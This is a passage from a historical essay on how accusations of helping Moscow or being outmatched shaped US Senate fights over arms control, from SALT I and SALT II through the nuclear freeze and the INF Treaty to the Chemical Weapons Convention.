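Nixon had built his career on fighting Communism, and few senators could picture him as a dupe, but he still worked to reassure the right. Kreps and colleagues quote him telling an aide, just before the Moscow summit, to "pick off individual Senators" on the right and tell them the president "is not being taken in." During the summit the same aide observed that right-wing Republicans might be unhappy but had "nowhere else to go." In August the Senate approved the ABM Treaty 88 to 2. The Interim Agreement passed the Senate by the same margin and the House by 329 to 7, although Democrats controlled both chambers.

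Even Nixon had to make concessions to win support for the SALT I agreements. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on new weapons, and the administration agreed to fund the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later said the government was "determined to do" this anyway. Soon after the votes, the White House also purged the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, partly to please hawks. Edmund Muskie, a dovish Democratic senator from Maine, complained in the Congressional Record that the agreements ought to bring taxpayers an immediate saving on defence.

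The military's influence also shaped what the negotiators asked for. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, argues that Nixon and Kissinger did not pursue a ban on MIRVs partly because the Chiefs and Laird opposed one. Kissinger blamed the Soviets, but the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, believed his own government had never seriously sought a ban. If Smith was right, what the hawks demanded for their support in 1972 helped create the danger they later warned of, because in 1974 the Soviet Union began putting multiple warheads on missiles much larger than the American ones.

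Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, had given the test ban an important endorsement in 1963. He knew he could not stop SALT I, so he attached a condition to the next treaty. His amendment asked the president to seek terms that would not leave the United States with levels of intercontinental forces "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union." Nixon backed it, and the Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35. Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824* dates the vote to 14 September 1972.

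The Jackson Amendment turned the relative-gains charge into a rule. When others argued that American technology made up for smaller numbers, Jackson replied that "technology cannot substitute for numbers," according to the Congressional Record (1972). He also wanted to count throw-weight, the load a missile can carry towards its target, because Soviet missiles carried far more. *The Jackson Amendment* (2009), an essay by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon for Arms Control Wonk, quotes him asking for equal launchers "taking account of throw weight differentials." Krepon thinks Jackson wanted a principle that nobody could vote against and that he could then use to judge whatever the negotiators agreed to.

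The first half of Jackson's standard was met quickly. At Vladivostok in November 1974, Brezhnev and Gerald Ford, who had succeeded Nixon, agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 launchers and bombers, with no more than 1,320 of them carrying MIRVs, but throw-weight stayed unequal.

### Team B and the Committee on the Present Danger

Ford might have turned the Vladivostok deal into a treaty in 1976, but Ronald Reagan challenged him from the right for the Republican nomination that year. Ford stopped using the word "détente" and put the nearly finished treaty on hold. Miller notes that Ford later regretted this.

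The same contest helped produce an unusual review of secret intelligence. Hard-line members of the president's intelligence advisory board believed the annual estimates of Soviet forces were too complacent, and they wanted outsiders to write a rival version. They had some grounds for this view. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, reports that in 1964 the agencies expected Moscow to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, when it actually had 1,371. CIA director William Colby rejected the board's idea in 1975. His successor, George Bush, accepted it the next year, which the Los Angeles Times (1993) describes as a sop to the Republican right.

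The outsiders became known as Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led the panel on Soviet objectives. Its members included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence who had helped to negotiate SALT I and then turned against SALT II. The panel concluded that Moscow was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and that within ten years it might feel strong enough for "direct military challenges to Western vital interests." These conclusions soon leaked to the press. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends the exercise, arguing that official analysts had looked at each Soviet programme in isolation. Garthoff, who had worked on SALT I himself, thinks the panel cared more about promoting its own views than about improving the estimates.

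In November 1976, days after Jimmy Carter won the presidency, Nitze, Pipes and others launched the Committee on the Present Danger to campaign against détente. It gave the opposition to SALT II a staff, a list of eminent members and a supply of technical pamphlets. A pamphlet from March 1979 reported a poll in which 71 percent of people with an opinion either opposed the treaty or wanted more protection for American interests first. Support was 20 percent. The 71 percent included people who might have accepted a stronger treaty, but senators could read it as a warning.

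The committee's allies targeted Paul Warnke early on, after Carter chose him in 1977 to run the arms control agency and lead the SALT delegation. Warnke, a lawyer who had served in the Pentagon, had argued in a 1975 article that the United States should hold back on some weapons and see whether the Soviets followed. Critics could fairly reply that the Soviets might pull ahead instead. Nitze went further, telling a senator who asked whether he thought himself a better American than Warnke, "I really do."

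The Senate confirmed Warnke by 70 votes to 29 as head of the agency but by only 58 to 40 as negotiator. The 40 votes against him were six more than opponents would need to defeat any treaty he negotiated.

### The technical case against SALT II

Carter began by asking Moscow for much deeper cuts than Ford had, which derailed the talks for a time. He and Brezhnev finally signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by the American Presidency Project, allowed each side 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 from 1981. Now that the totals were equal, it was the critics who pointed to what they left out.

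Opponents of SALT II first objected to its terms on heavy missiles. The treaty let the Soviet Union keep 308 missiles of a size it barred the United States from building, and the largest, the SS-18, could carry ten warheads. *Brown's Deceit on Warhead Limits*, a column on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, calculated that the treaty would give Moscow 6,152 land-based warheads of 1.2 megatons each, against 1,650 American ones of 0.17 megatons. The Soviet warheads would have 26 times the total explosive power. Moscow would reach 6,152 warheads by filling its quota of 820 land-based MIRV missiles with 308 SS-18s carrying ten warheads each and 512 SS-19s carrying six.

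The count was reasonable, but the ratio compared total yields instead of the area they would destroy, the same mistake Admiral Ward made in 1963. Correcting it cuts the ratio from 26 to about 14. Soviet records later showed that most of these warheads had yields of about half a megaton, which cuts it further, to about 8. The comparison also left out submarines and bombers, which carried most of the American warheads. Defenders of the treaty added that it stopped Moscow from putting even more warheads on each SS-18, so without it the balance would have been worse by the critics' own measure.

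The second argument concerned American silos, each a fixed target that two accurate warheads had a good chance of destroying. Since 210 SS-18s would carry 2,100 warheads, Moscow could aim two at nearly every American silo while using only 210 of its 1,400 missiles. Critics accepted that American submarines would survive, but argued that their missiles were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos. A president could therefore retaliate only against cities, and would then lose American cities to the missiles Moscow had held back. Critics argued that a president who foresaw this might give way in a crisis. They called the years before new American missiles would be ready the "window of vulnerability."

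Supporters of the treaty replied that no Soviet leader could count on such an attack. Thousands of warheads would have to arrive almost together, on routes nobody had tested, and Moscow would have to trust the president not to retaliate. The CIA estimated in 1980 that American submarines and bombers could by themselves destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy by value. The treaty did not create the problem, either. In May 1979, in remarks preserved in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the administration argued that every planned increase in defence would be necessary without SALT, and that "many more would be needed as well."

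Critics also objected that the treaty did not count the Backfire, a Soviet medium bomber that they said could reach the United States if it refuelled in the air or flew one way. Croker (2012), in a study written while the treaty was still in dispute, called the Backfire one of the opponents' most popular issues. Supporters answered that Moscow had built the aircraft for use around its own borders and at sea. Brezhnev had also given Carter a written promise to build no more than 30 a year and not to extend their range. The treaty also did not count American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet cities.

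A further complaint, harder to answer, was that every weapon promised to win support for SALT I had since been cancelled, delayed or stretched out. *The United States and SALT* (1979), a broadcast that presented both sides, included this charge, and Carter had in fact cancelled the B-1 in 1977. Hawks who had voted for SALT I in return for new weapons had reason to ask for more in 1979, and sooner.

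### Carter's search for an endorser

In November 1978 Madeleine Albright, then a White House aide, calculated that the administration needed to keep all its votes and win 20 of the 24 undecided senators. Kreps and colleagues use White House papers to trace what Carter did next.

Winning over the Joint Chiefs was the easier half of the task. They backed the treaty after what one Pentagon official called a "silent bargaining process" over weapons. Less than two weeks before the Vienna summit, Carter approved the MX, a new missile with ten warheads that SALT II permitted. It was meant to move among many shelters so that the Soviets could not target it, and it could threaten their silos. The MX was therefore both a concession to win support for the treaty and an answer to the argument about the window of vulnerability.

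Carter then needed the support of a hawkish senator. To please Jackson, the administration had put Jackson's protégé, Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, on the delegation as the Joint Chiefs' representative. But Rowny resigned on the eve of the summit, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader, wanted to be president. In May, Carter's staff predicted that Baker would look for a way to support SALT while making the administration pay "a huge and well-publicized price." On 27 June he came out against the treaty.

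That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat with a reputation for knowing defence. Other senators said openly that they would follow someone like him. "It hurts your head," Lawton Chiles of Florida said of SALT, explaining why senators looked for a colleague they could trust. Nunn had doubts about verification, but mostly he wanted a larger military budget. In August he and two colleagues asked for growth of at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, compared with the 3 percent Carter had proposed.

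Carter was willing to bargain but objected to the figure, which was more than the Pentagon had requested. His advisers worried that he would seem to be buying votes at a time of high inflation. Three Senate doves had already written to warn him against building up arms that the treaty did not cover. He made some concessions in October, and on 12 December he announced an increase of about 4 percent. Five days later Nunn and eighteen other senators wrote that the country's military position was still slipping, though people expected Nunn to vote for the treaty.

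### Cuba, Iran and Afghanistan

At the end of August 1979, Frank Church, who now chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and faced a difficult re-election in Idaho, publicised the discovery of a Soviet army brigade in Cuba. He said the Senate would not approve SALT II while the troops stayed, and the hearings stalled. The brigade had probably been there since the early 1960s and had nothing to do with the treaty, but the affair made Americans ask what else their intelligence agencies had missed. The Iranian revolution had already deprived the United States of listening posts that tracked Soviet missile tests, so the cheating charge had more substance than in 1972.

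Guidry (1979) reported on 26 October, in *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd*, that SALT II had cleared what might be its last big obstacle in committee and that the majority leader, Robert Byrd, was leaning towards it. On 4 November Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Five days later the committee approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6, short of the two-thirds majority it would need on the Senate floor.

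An energy tax bill then pushed the debate towards 1980, according to the news report *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year*, while opponents leaked a hostile staff paper from the Armed Services Committee. In December that committee issued a report by Jackson condemning the treaty, though Nunn voted against releasing it. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of the month, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked Byrd to delay the Senate's consideration of SALT II. Carter said he still thought the treaty was in the national interest, but the Senate never voted on it.

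### Why the treaty never reached a vote

Rowny later said that SALT II had been "dead in the water for several months" before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. His oral history, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*, puts the treaty's support at about 55 votes. On this reading, the charge that the treaty favoured Moscow had already defeated it, and the invasion gave Carter a dignified way out. Miller's observation that even sympathetic senators were glad to avoid a vote supports this reading.

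But Rowny had resigned in protest, and a count of 55 does not show how undecided senators would have voted once Nunn declared his position. Dan Caldwell, who wrote a book on the ratification debate, concluded that the treaty would have passed in mid or late August 1979. One Senate opponent told The Washington Post that autumn, "I smell ratification." Carter was still negotiating over the defence budget in December, which would have made little sense if he had thought the treaty was lost.

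The record best supports the view that SALT II was within reach but short of votes, and that the invasion of Afghanistan ended its chances. But the charge of helping Moscow did much to delay the treaty until the brigade scare, the hostage crisis and the invasion. It led Ford to shelve the deal in 1976, before any of these events, and it prolonged the search for an endorser through the second half of 1979. With a comfortable margin, the treaty could have gone to a vote before the invasion, which then seemed to confirm the critics' general view of Soviet intentions, though it gave senators no new information about silos, throw-weight or the Backfire.

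### Limits without ratification

Both governments observed the treaty anyway. Reagan had attacked it in the 1980 campaign, but as president he agreed to keep within its terms as long as Moscow did. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that Brezhnev made a similar statement. Reagan abandoned the arrangement in 1986. His administration accused the Soviets of encoding data from missile tests and of developing a second new type of missile where the treaty allowed one. Moscow largely kept to the numerical limits, which were the treaty's main subject.

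Soviet archives that opened in the 1990s and 2000s make it possible to check the estimates behind the campaign against SALT II. In the table below, the bomber data come from Garthoff and the rest from Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). Accuracy is the radius of the circle within which half of the warheads land.

| Subject | American estimate | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
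| Backfire bombers by 1984 | 500 (Team B) | 235 |
| Accuracy of the improved missiles tested from 1977 | 220 to 280 metres | 350 to 430 metres |
| Pressure the strongest silos could withstand, in pounds per square inch | 5,000 or more | 1,500 |
| Land-based missile warheads in the 1980s | About 10,000 by 1988, assuming Moscow ignored SALT II | 6,200 to 6,500 planned |

Whether the window of vulnerability existed depends on this difference in accuracy. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 300 metres. With an accuracy of 250 metres, two warheads per silo would destroy about 86 percent of the silos, leaving some 140 of 1,000 American missiles. With an accuracy of 400 metres, they would destroy about 54 percent, leaving some 460. Podvig calculates that by 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier.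 Washington had dropped the idea of a window of vulnerability sooner. In 1983 a presidential commission reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible, and recommended putting the MX in the silos that were supposed to be defenceless.

Team B was not the only source of these errors. Podvig believes that it pushed the official estimates toward its own views, while Garthoff thinks its direct effect was small and that later changes came from new evidence. The panel's own claims were poor. It predicted a mobile Soviet missile defence that never appeared, and it described a military build-up free of economic constraint just after Soviet leaders had slowed the growth of military spending.

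Its central claim, that Moscow believed it could win a nuclear war, is harder to test. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports a 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study that found the country could not win even by striking first. Retired officers have reasons to remember themselves as cautious, but their account is supported by Podvig's documents, which show that the Soviets spent heavily to help their missiles survive an attack and dropped a guided warhead that would have made a first strike more effective. Podvig does not conclude that the build-up was harmless. He thinks the momentum of the arms industry drove it and the same internal forces limited its size, so SALT II may have restrained Moscow less than its American supporters claimed.

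## The nuclear freeze and the INF Treaty, 1982 to 1988

Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 as a leading critic of SALT II and was slow to propose a replacement. According to *Nuclear Freeze* (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982), a briefing written for Congress, the delay left a void that a citizens' movement filled with its own proposal. Reagan accused some of the movement's backers of serving Moscow. Five years later, when he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, conservatives accused him of much the same thing.

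### The freeze proposal

Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, began drafting the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in December 1979, and peace groups published it in April 1980. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, a history sympathetic to the movement, several large peace groups had until then wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying weapons on its own. Forsberg told them that if they made the halt mutual, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you." In five polls in 1983, an average of 72 percent of respondents supported a mutual halt and 20 percent opposed it.

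A mutual freeze answered the simplest overtaking charge, that Moscow would go on building while Americans stopped. The relative-gains charge was harder to answer. Reagan argued that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would make its lead permanent. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, proposed an immediate freeze. Henry Jackson, whose amendment had demanded equal numbers after SALT I, and John Warner of Virginia offered a rival resolution calling for a freeze only at "equal and sharply reduced levels." Reagan endorsed their resolution.

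Lowenthal and Freedman found that the Soviets led in launchers, throw-weight and total explosive power, while the Americans led in warheads and accuracy. Soviet missiles were newer, so a freeze would have left the United States with the older force. It would also have stopped the new American bomber, the MX missile and new submarines. How much this mattered depended largely on whether the window of vulnerability was real, and Soviet records later suggested that it was not.

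The charge that Moscow could cheat had better grounds. The freeze covered production, and satellites could count silos and watch complete test flights but could not see inside factories. Some Soviet silos could in principle fire a second missile, so a stockpile hidden nearby might have been dangerous. Inspectors could have helped, but Moscow had usually refused to admit them.

### Reagan and the Reader's Digest

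The administration ran a large campaign against the freeze. Robert McFarlane, a White House national security official, chaired a group drawn from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies, and told its members to make speeches around the country. In July 1982 Reagan said a freeze would leave the United States "desperately vulnerable to nuclear blackmail."

That autumn Reagan turned his attention from the proposal to the people behind it. On 24 September a member of the National Security Council staff sent Reagan's national security adviser an advance copy of a magazine article (Stearman, 1982, *Readers' Digest Article on Soviet Role in Nuclear Freeze Movement*). In the article, *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, Barron (1982) wrote that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had become preoccupied with "active measures", its term for covert efforts to sway opinion abroad.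 He presented the freeze as one of these campaigns, intended to give Moscow military superiority.

Ten days later Reagan spoke to veterans' groups in Columbus, Ohio. After his prepared remarks, he brought up the demonstrators he had passed on the way in. He said the movement was inspired by "some who want the weakening of America" and who were manipulating honest people (Reagan Library, 1982). On 11 November he told reporters that there was "plenty of evidence" and that foreign agents had been sent to "help instigate and help create" the movement. The next day the White House press office named the Reader's Digest as its principal source, according to The Michigan Daily.

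Reagan qualified the accusation, saying that the overwhelming majority of the movement's supporters were sincere and that he did not mean the manipulators were Americans. Forsberg made use of this in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*, replying that the president had claimed only that the Soviets tried to infiltrate the campaign, and that the article made just three specific allegations against it. In December, however, Reagan went further and wrongly said that Leonid Brezhnev had been the first to propose a freeze. In February 1981, Brezhnev had offered to freeze medium-range missiles in Europe, but peace groups had published Forsberg's text ten months earlier, and Lyndon Johnson had proposed a verified freeze on long-range missiles and bombers in 1964.

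### What the FBI found

In July 1982 Edward O'Malley, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, testified about Soviet "active measures" to the House Intelligence Committee behind closed doors. The committee published most of the testimony at the end of the year, and White House aides collected the passages that helped Reagan in a file, now at the Reagan Library, titled *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982).

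These passages showed a real Soviet effort to influence the peace movement. The KGB secretly passed money to the American Communist Party. Party members held the main posts in the U.S. Peace Council, the American branch of the World Peace Council, which was the largest Soviet front organisation. KGB officers asked their contacts in the peace movement to report on meetings, help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets. The party and the Peace Council also helped plan a rally in New York on 12 June 1982. O'Malley said it had drawn some 500,000 people, but he would not attribute the turnout to the two groups. Edward Boland, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the committee, concluded that nothing in the hearings showed that Moscow was running or manipulating the freeze campaign.

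A Wall Street Journal editorial on 20 December, preserved in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 1983* (1983), made the best case against Boland's reading. It argued that critics worried Communists had helped direct the protest at Washington rather than at the Soviet build-up, and that no serious critic had said Communists produced the crowd. The editorial noted that few placards at the rally had mentioned the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan. It urged the movement to expel Communists, as American trade unions had done.

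The editorial had a point, since O'Malley's evidence included a report that the Peace Council had tried to shift the rally's theme in this way. But whatever the Communists did to the slogans, the freeze proposal called for the Soviet Union and the United States to stop the same things.

In March 1983 the FBI gave its own conclusion in a 29-page report, and C.W. Young, a Florida Republican on the committee, released an unclassified version. According to the Associated Press account in The Michigan Daily (1983), the bureau said that the KGB was cultivating religious leaders and collecting details about activists it might recruit. The bureau did not believe that the Soviets had "achieved a dominant role" in the movement or that they directly controlled or manipulated it. In January a White House aide had already advised that Reagan say no more on the subject, while defending what he called the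 president's "careful and limited statement that there is influence." The evidence supported that statement but not the claim that foreign agents had helped create the movement.

The accusation seems to have lost the freeze few votes. In November 1982, a month after the Columbus speech, voters approved it in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot. Wisconsin had approved it in September. Jagoda (1982), in *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states*, put the average margin at 60 percent to 40. Polls on the freeze barely changed between 1982 and 1983. The investigations of 1960 had split SANE, an earlier peace group, but the National Council of Churches, the Roman Catholic Church and dozens of other mainstream bodies backed the freeze, and they were hard to portray as Soviet tools.

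### The votes in Congress, and what changed without a law

In August 1982 the House rejected an immediate freeze, adopting Reagan's preferred wording by 204 to 202. On 4 May 1983, after more than forty hours of debate over seven weeks, a new House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. Shortly before the final vote, Reagan's supporters had amended it so that any freeze would lapse unless both countries then cut their weapons within a set time. The resolution was not binding, and both sides claimed victory, as Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't* reported. On 31 October the Republican-controlled Senate voted 58 to 40 to table Kennedy's version, which killed it without a direct vote.

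Even a victory in the Senate would not have produced a freeze. Congress can urge a president to seek an agreement but cannot negotiate one, and Reagan would almost certainly have vetoed the resolution. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost 49 states. The freeze failed because it needed the cooperation of a president who opposed it on other grounds and still won reelection, not because of the loyalty charge.

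The freeze movement did affect how Reagan talked about nuclear war. On 17 April 1982, a few weeks after the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution appeared, he said in a radio address that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought," and he kept repeating the line. On 9 May he proposed deep cuts in long-range missiles. In autumn 1983 he told Secretary of State George Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

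Wittner believes that public pressure forced these changes. The timing of the speeches and of the remark to Shultz, which mentioned the pressure, supports him. But Reagan had offered to abolish a whole class of missiles in November 1981, before the freeze reached Congress. The movement probably did more to hurry him toward negotiations than to determine what he asked for.

### A ban on one class of missile

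That 1981 offer concerned land-based missiles with ranges between those of battlefield and intercontinental weapons. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had begun to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO responded in 1979 by deciding to put 572 American missiles there, including the fast Pershing II, unless talks made them unnecessary. Under Reagan's "zero option," NATO would cancel its missiles if Moscow scrapped the SS-20s and its older missiles of similar range. Many people thought he had designed the offer to be refused, since it asked Moscow to give up missiles it already had in exchange for missiles NATO had not yet deployed. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviets walked out of the talks.

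Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985 and eventually accepted more than Reagan had first asked. Goldfien points to his flexibility on two old obstacles, inspections of Soviet nuclear sites and the Soviet demand that British and French weapons count against the American total. Gorbachev also agreed to destroy the missiles based in Soviet Asia. He and Reagan signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

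This result gives some support to Reagan's case against the freeze. A freeze in 1982 would have left the SS-20s in place and kept the Pershings out of Europe, giving Moscow less reason to give up its missiles. ADST's *The INF Treaty Part III* (2016), which introduces the recollections of the American negotiator Maynard Glitman, credits NATO's unity and Gorbachev's realisation that eliminating the missiles on both sides was better than facing the Pershings. Wittner gives more credit to the peace movement and quotes Gorbachev saying that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. Both influences were probably necessary, since Gorbachev's predecessors had faced the same Pershings and walked out of the talks.

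### Reagan accused

In the week before the signing, Howard Phillips, head of the Conservative Caucus, called Reagan a "useful idiot for Soviet propaganda." Richard Viguerie, who raised money for conservative causes, said the president had "quit the fight." According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Hit Reagan on Treaty*, even Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, went to the White House and objected to Reagan's suggestion that the treaty's critics were uninformed.

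Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition in the Senate. Papers Past's *Ratifications of I.N.F. pact begin* reported that he called the treaty "an engraved invitation to cheat." He also complained that it destroyed the missiles but let each side keep the warheads, an objection that Time's *Missiles INF Faces a Final Hurdle* said made him sound like a liberal. Officials answered that the United States had insisted on keeping the warheads, partly to save scarce nuclear material and partly to keep Soviet inspectors away from American designs.

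Other critics worried that removing American missiles from Europe might make Moscow bolder even if it complied fully with the treaty, because missiles that could strike Soviet territory from Germany or Britain helped to offset the Soviet advantage in tanks and troops. Henry Kissinger saw serious deficiencies in the treaty but supported ratification, because a Senate rejection would have caused a crisis in NATO. His argument applied only once the treaty had been negotiated.

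Few senators sided with Helms. On 23 May 1988 the Senate voted 81 to 13 to set aside his proposal to delay the treaty until the president certified that Soviet figures for the SS-20 were accurate. Two days later it voted 89 to 9 to reject an amendment on withdrawal if either side gave false information. Helms also argued that Gorbachev lacked the authority to sign because he was a party official, not a member of the government. The delays irritated both parties, since Reagan was about to leave for a summit in Moscow. Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 586* (1988) records the final vote on 27 May as 93 to 5. Reagan thanked Dole and the Democratic leader, Robert Byrd, and invited both to the exchange of documents.

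### Why the attack on Reagan failed

Reagan's record made the INF Treaty easier to defend. He had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and built up American forces for six years, so few people could believe that he was naive about Moscow. Because the build-up had already given hawks most of the weapons they wanted, he had little need to offer concessions like those Jimmy Carter had tried to arrange for SALT II. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2012), Republicans wanted the treaty in an election year as proof of "peace through strength." Democrats, who held 54 seats in the Senate, wanted arms control too. Opposition therefore had to come from the right wing of the president's own party, which had few votes.

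The INF Treaty's terms helped it as much as who was presenting it. SALT I had left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States, which critics could show with two numbers. Under the INF Treaty, Moscow had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as Washington, so the same comparison now favoured the United States. The treaty also answered the charge of Soviet cheating more thoroughly than any earlier agreement had. Inspectors could check the declared stocks, watch the missiles being destroyed and make short-notice visits for thirteen years, and each country stationed monitors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. In 1963 the two governments had failed to agree on whether three inspections a year were enough. A total ban was also easier to check than a ceiling, because a single banned missile seen after the deadline would prove a violation.

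Gorbachev made the Soviet Union look less threatening to Americans. Goldfien cites a poll from December 1987 in which 60 percent of Americans thought he was different from earlier Soviet leaders, and twice as many viewed him favourably as unfavourably. A friendly letter from the Soviet premier had embarrassed Adlai Stevenson in 1956, but by 1987 Gorbachev was popular enough in the United States that his support for a treaty did it no harm.

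These explanations are hard to separate. Goldfien bases a wider theory about which leaders can make peace on Reagan and Gorbachev, but we cannot tell from this case how much Reagan's reputation contributed, because the treaty's terms were better than any that a dove had brought to the Senate. A Democratic president with the same treaty would have faced a louder campaign from the right, but might still have won the thirteen Republican votes needed to reach 67.

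### Cheating, China and the end of the treaty

By the June 1991 deadline, the Soviet Union had destroyed the missiles the treaty banned. The hidden force of SS-20s that Helms feared never came to light. But in 1990 Americans learned that Moscow had given shorter-range missiles of a banned type to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without telling them, and the United States accused it of bad faith.

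Inspection rights under the treaty expired in 2001. In July 2014 the Obama administration announced that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range. American officials later identified it as the 9M729 and said the tests had begun in 2008. By their account, Russia had tested it at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships and aircraft, and at short range from a mobile launcher. They said Russia had combined the two to produce a banned weapon. Russia denied this, said the missile could not reach 500 kilometres, and accused the United States of building missile-defence sites in Europe whose launchers could fire cruise missiles. NATO governments backed the American finding in December 2018.

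Helms's prediction therefore came true, but about two decades late and under a different government. The United States detected the violation without inspectors, but neither protests nor sanctions made Russia stop, and by 2017 it had deployed the missile.

President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, and it left on 2 August 2019. He cited Russian cheating and China, which had never signed and had spent decades building the kinds of missiles that the two signatories had given up. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 percent of China's land-based missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. Vladimir Putin had complained in 2007 that other countries could build missiles that the treaty barred Russia from having.

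The charge was that the INF Treaty let China, which was not a party to it, overtake the United States, and it was correct about the number of missiles. Its weakness was that the treaty limited only ground-launched missiles, so the United States could still aim missiles at China from ships, submarines and aircraft. In 2019 no Asian ally had agreed to host new ones on land. The American withdrawal that year also released Russia from its legal obligation under the treaty. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days after withdrawing and placed a launcher for such missiles in the Philippines in 2024. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. China refused Trump's invitation to negotiate and still accepts no limit on its own missiles.

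## Three treaties after the Cold War: chemical weapons, nuclear tests and New START

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, which left American opponents of arms control without an obvious adversary to cite. Russia still had thousands of nuclear warheads, but it was poor and for some years friendly. Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea were hostile but much weaker, and China was only beginning to look like a rival. A former CIA director compared the change to slaying a dragon and then living in a jungle full of "poisonous snakes". Senator Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, quoted the line with approval in the Congressional Record (1999).

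Democratic presidents asked the Senate to consent to three contested treaties under these conditions. Nearly every Democrat voted for each one, so the result depended on how many Republicans joined them.

| Treaty | Date of vote | For and against | Votes needed | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 24 April 1997 | 74–26 | 67 | 29 of 55 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 13 October 1999 | 48–51 | 67 | 4 of 54 |
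| New START | 22 December 2010 | 71–26 | 65 | 13 of 42 |

### Poison gas and the rogue states

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, possession and use of poison gas, and international inspectors check compliance. The Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations negotiated it, and Bush signed it in January 1993. The Joint Chiefs, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry all backed it, according to *An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower 2008), which compares this treaty with the test ban. The treaty also placed little burden on the armed forces, because American law already required them to destroy their stocks of gas.

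Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention argued that it would bind countries that obey rules and leave the dangerous ones armed. Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria had not signed. Iran and Russia had signed, but critics doubted that either would give up all its chemical weapons. This extended the familiar charge of cheating to countries that had not joined the treaty. Three former Republican secretaries of defence, James Schlesinger, Caspar Weinberger and Donald Rumsfeld, testified against the treaty in April 1997. They warned that an unenforceable ban would lull the United States into neglecting its defences against gas.

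The argument was fair about those governments, but it was a weak reason to reject the treaty. The United States was destroying its gas however the Senate voted, so a no vote would not have preserved an American stockpile to match Iraq's. The treaty also required its members to restrict chemical sales to countries that stayed outside. Those restrictions would make it harder for Iraq and North Korea to buy ingredients for chemical weapons, and would hurt American exporters if the Senate refused consent.

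Critics had a stronger complaint about Article X, which promises members the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for protection against chemical weapons. They read this as a duty to show Iran how American masks and detectors work. The worry had some technical basis. An army that can protect its own soldiers can use gas more freely, and one that understands a mask's filter can look for an agent that gets through it. The administration answered that the treaty forbids helping anyone acquire chemical weapons and lets each member choose what kind of help to give, so a shipment of antidotes would meet the obligation.

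Bob Dole, the former Republican leader in the Senate, played a large part in both the treaty's first failure and its eventual success. In September 1996, while running against Clinton for president, he wrote to his successor, Trent Lott, expressing reservations about the treaty. Moderate Republicans backed away, and the administration withdrew it days before the vote. Bower considers the letter a calculated move to hurt Clinton before the election, but also blames the White House for complacency. It had let Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan official who ran a small think tank, send the Senate a stream of papers calling the treaty unverifiable.

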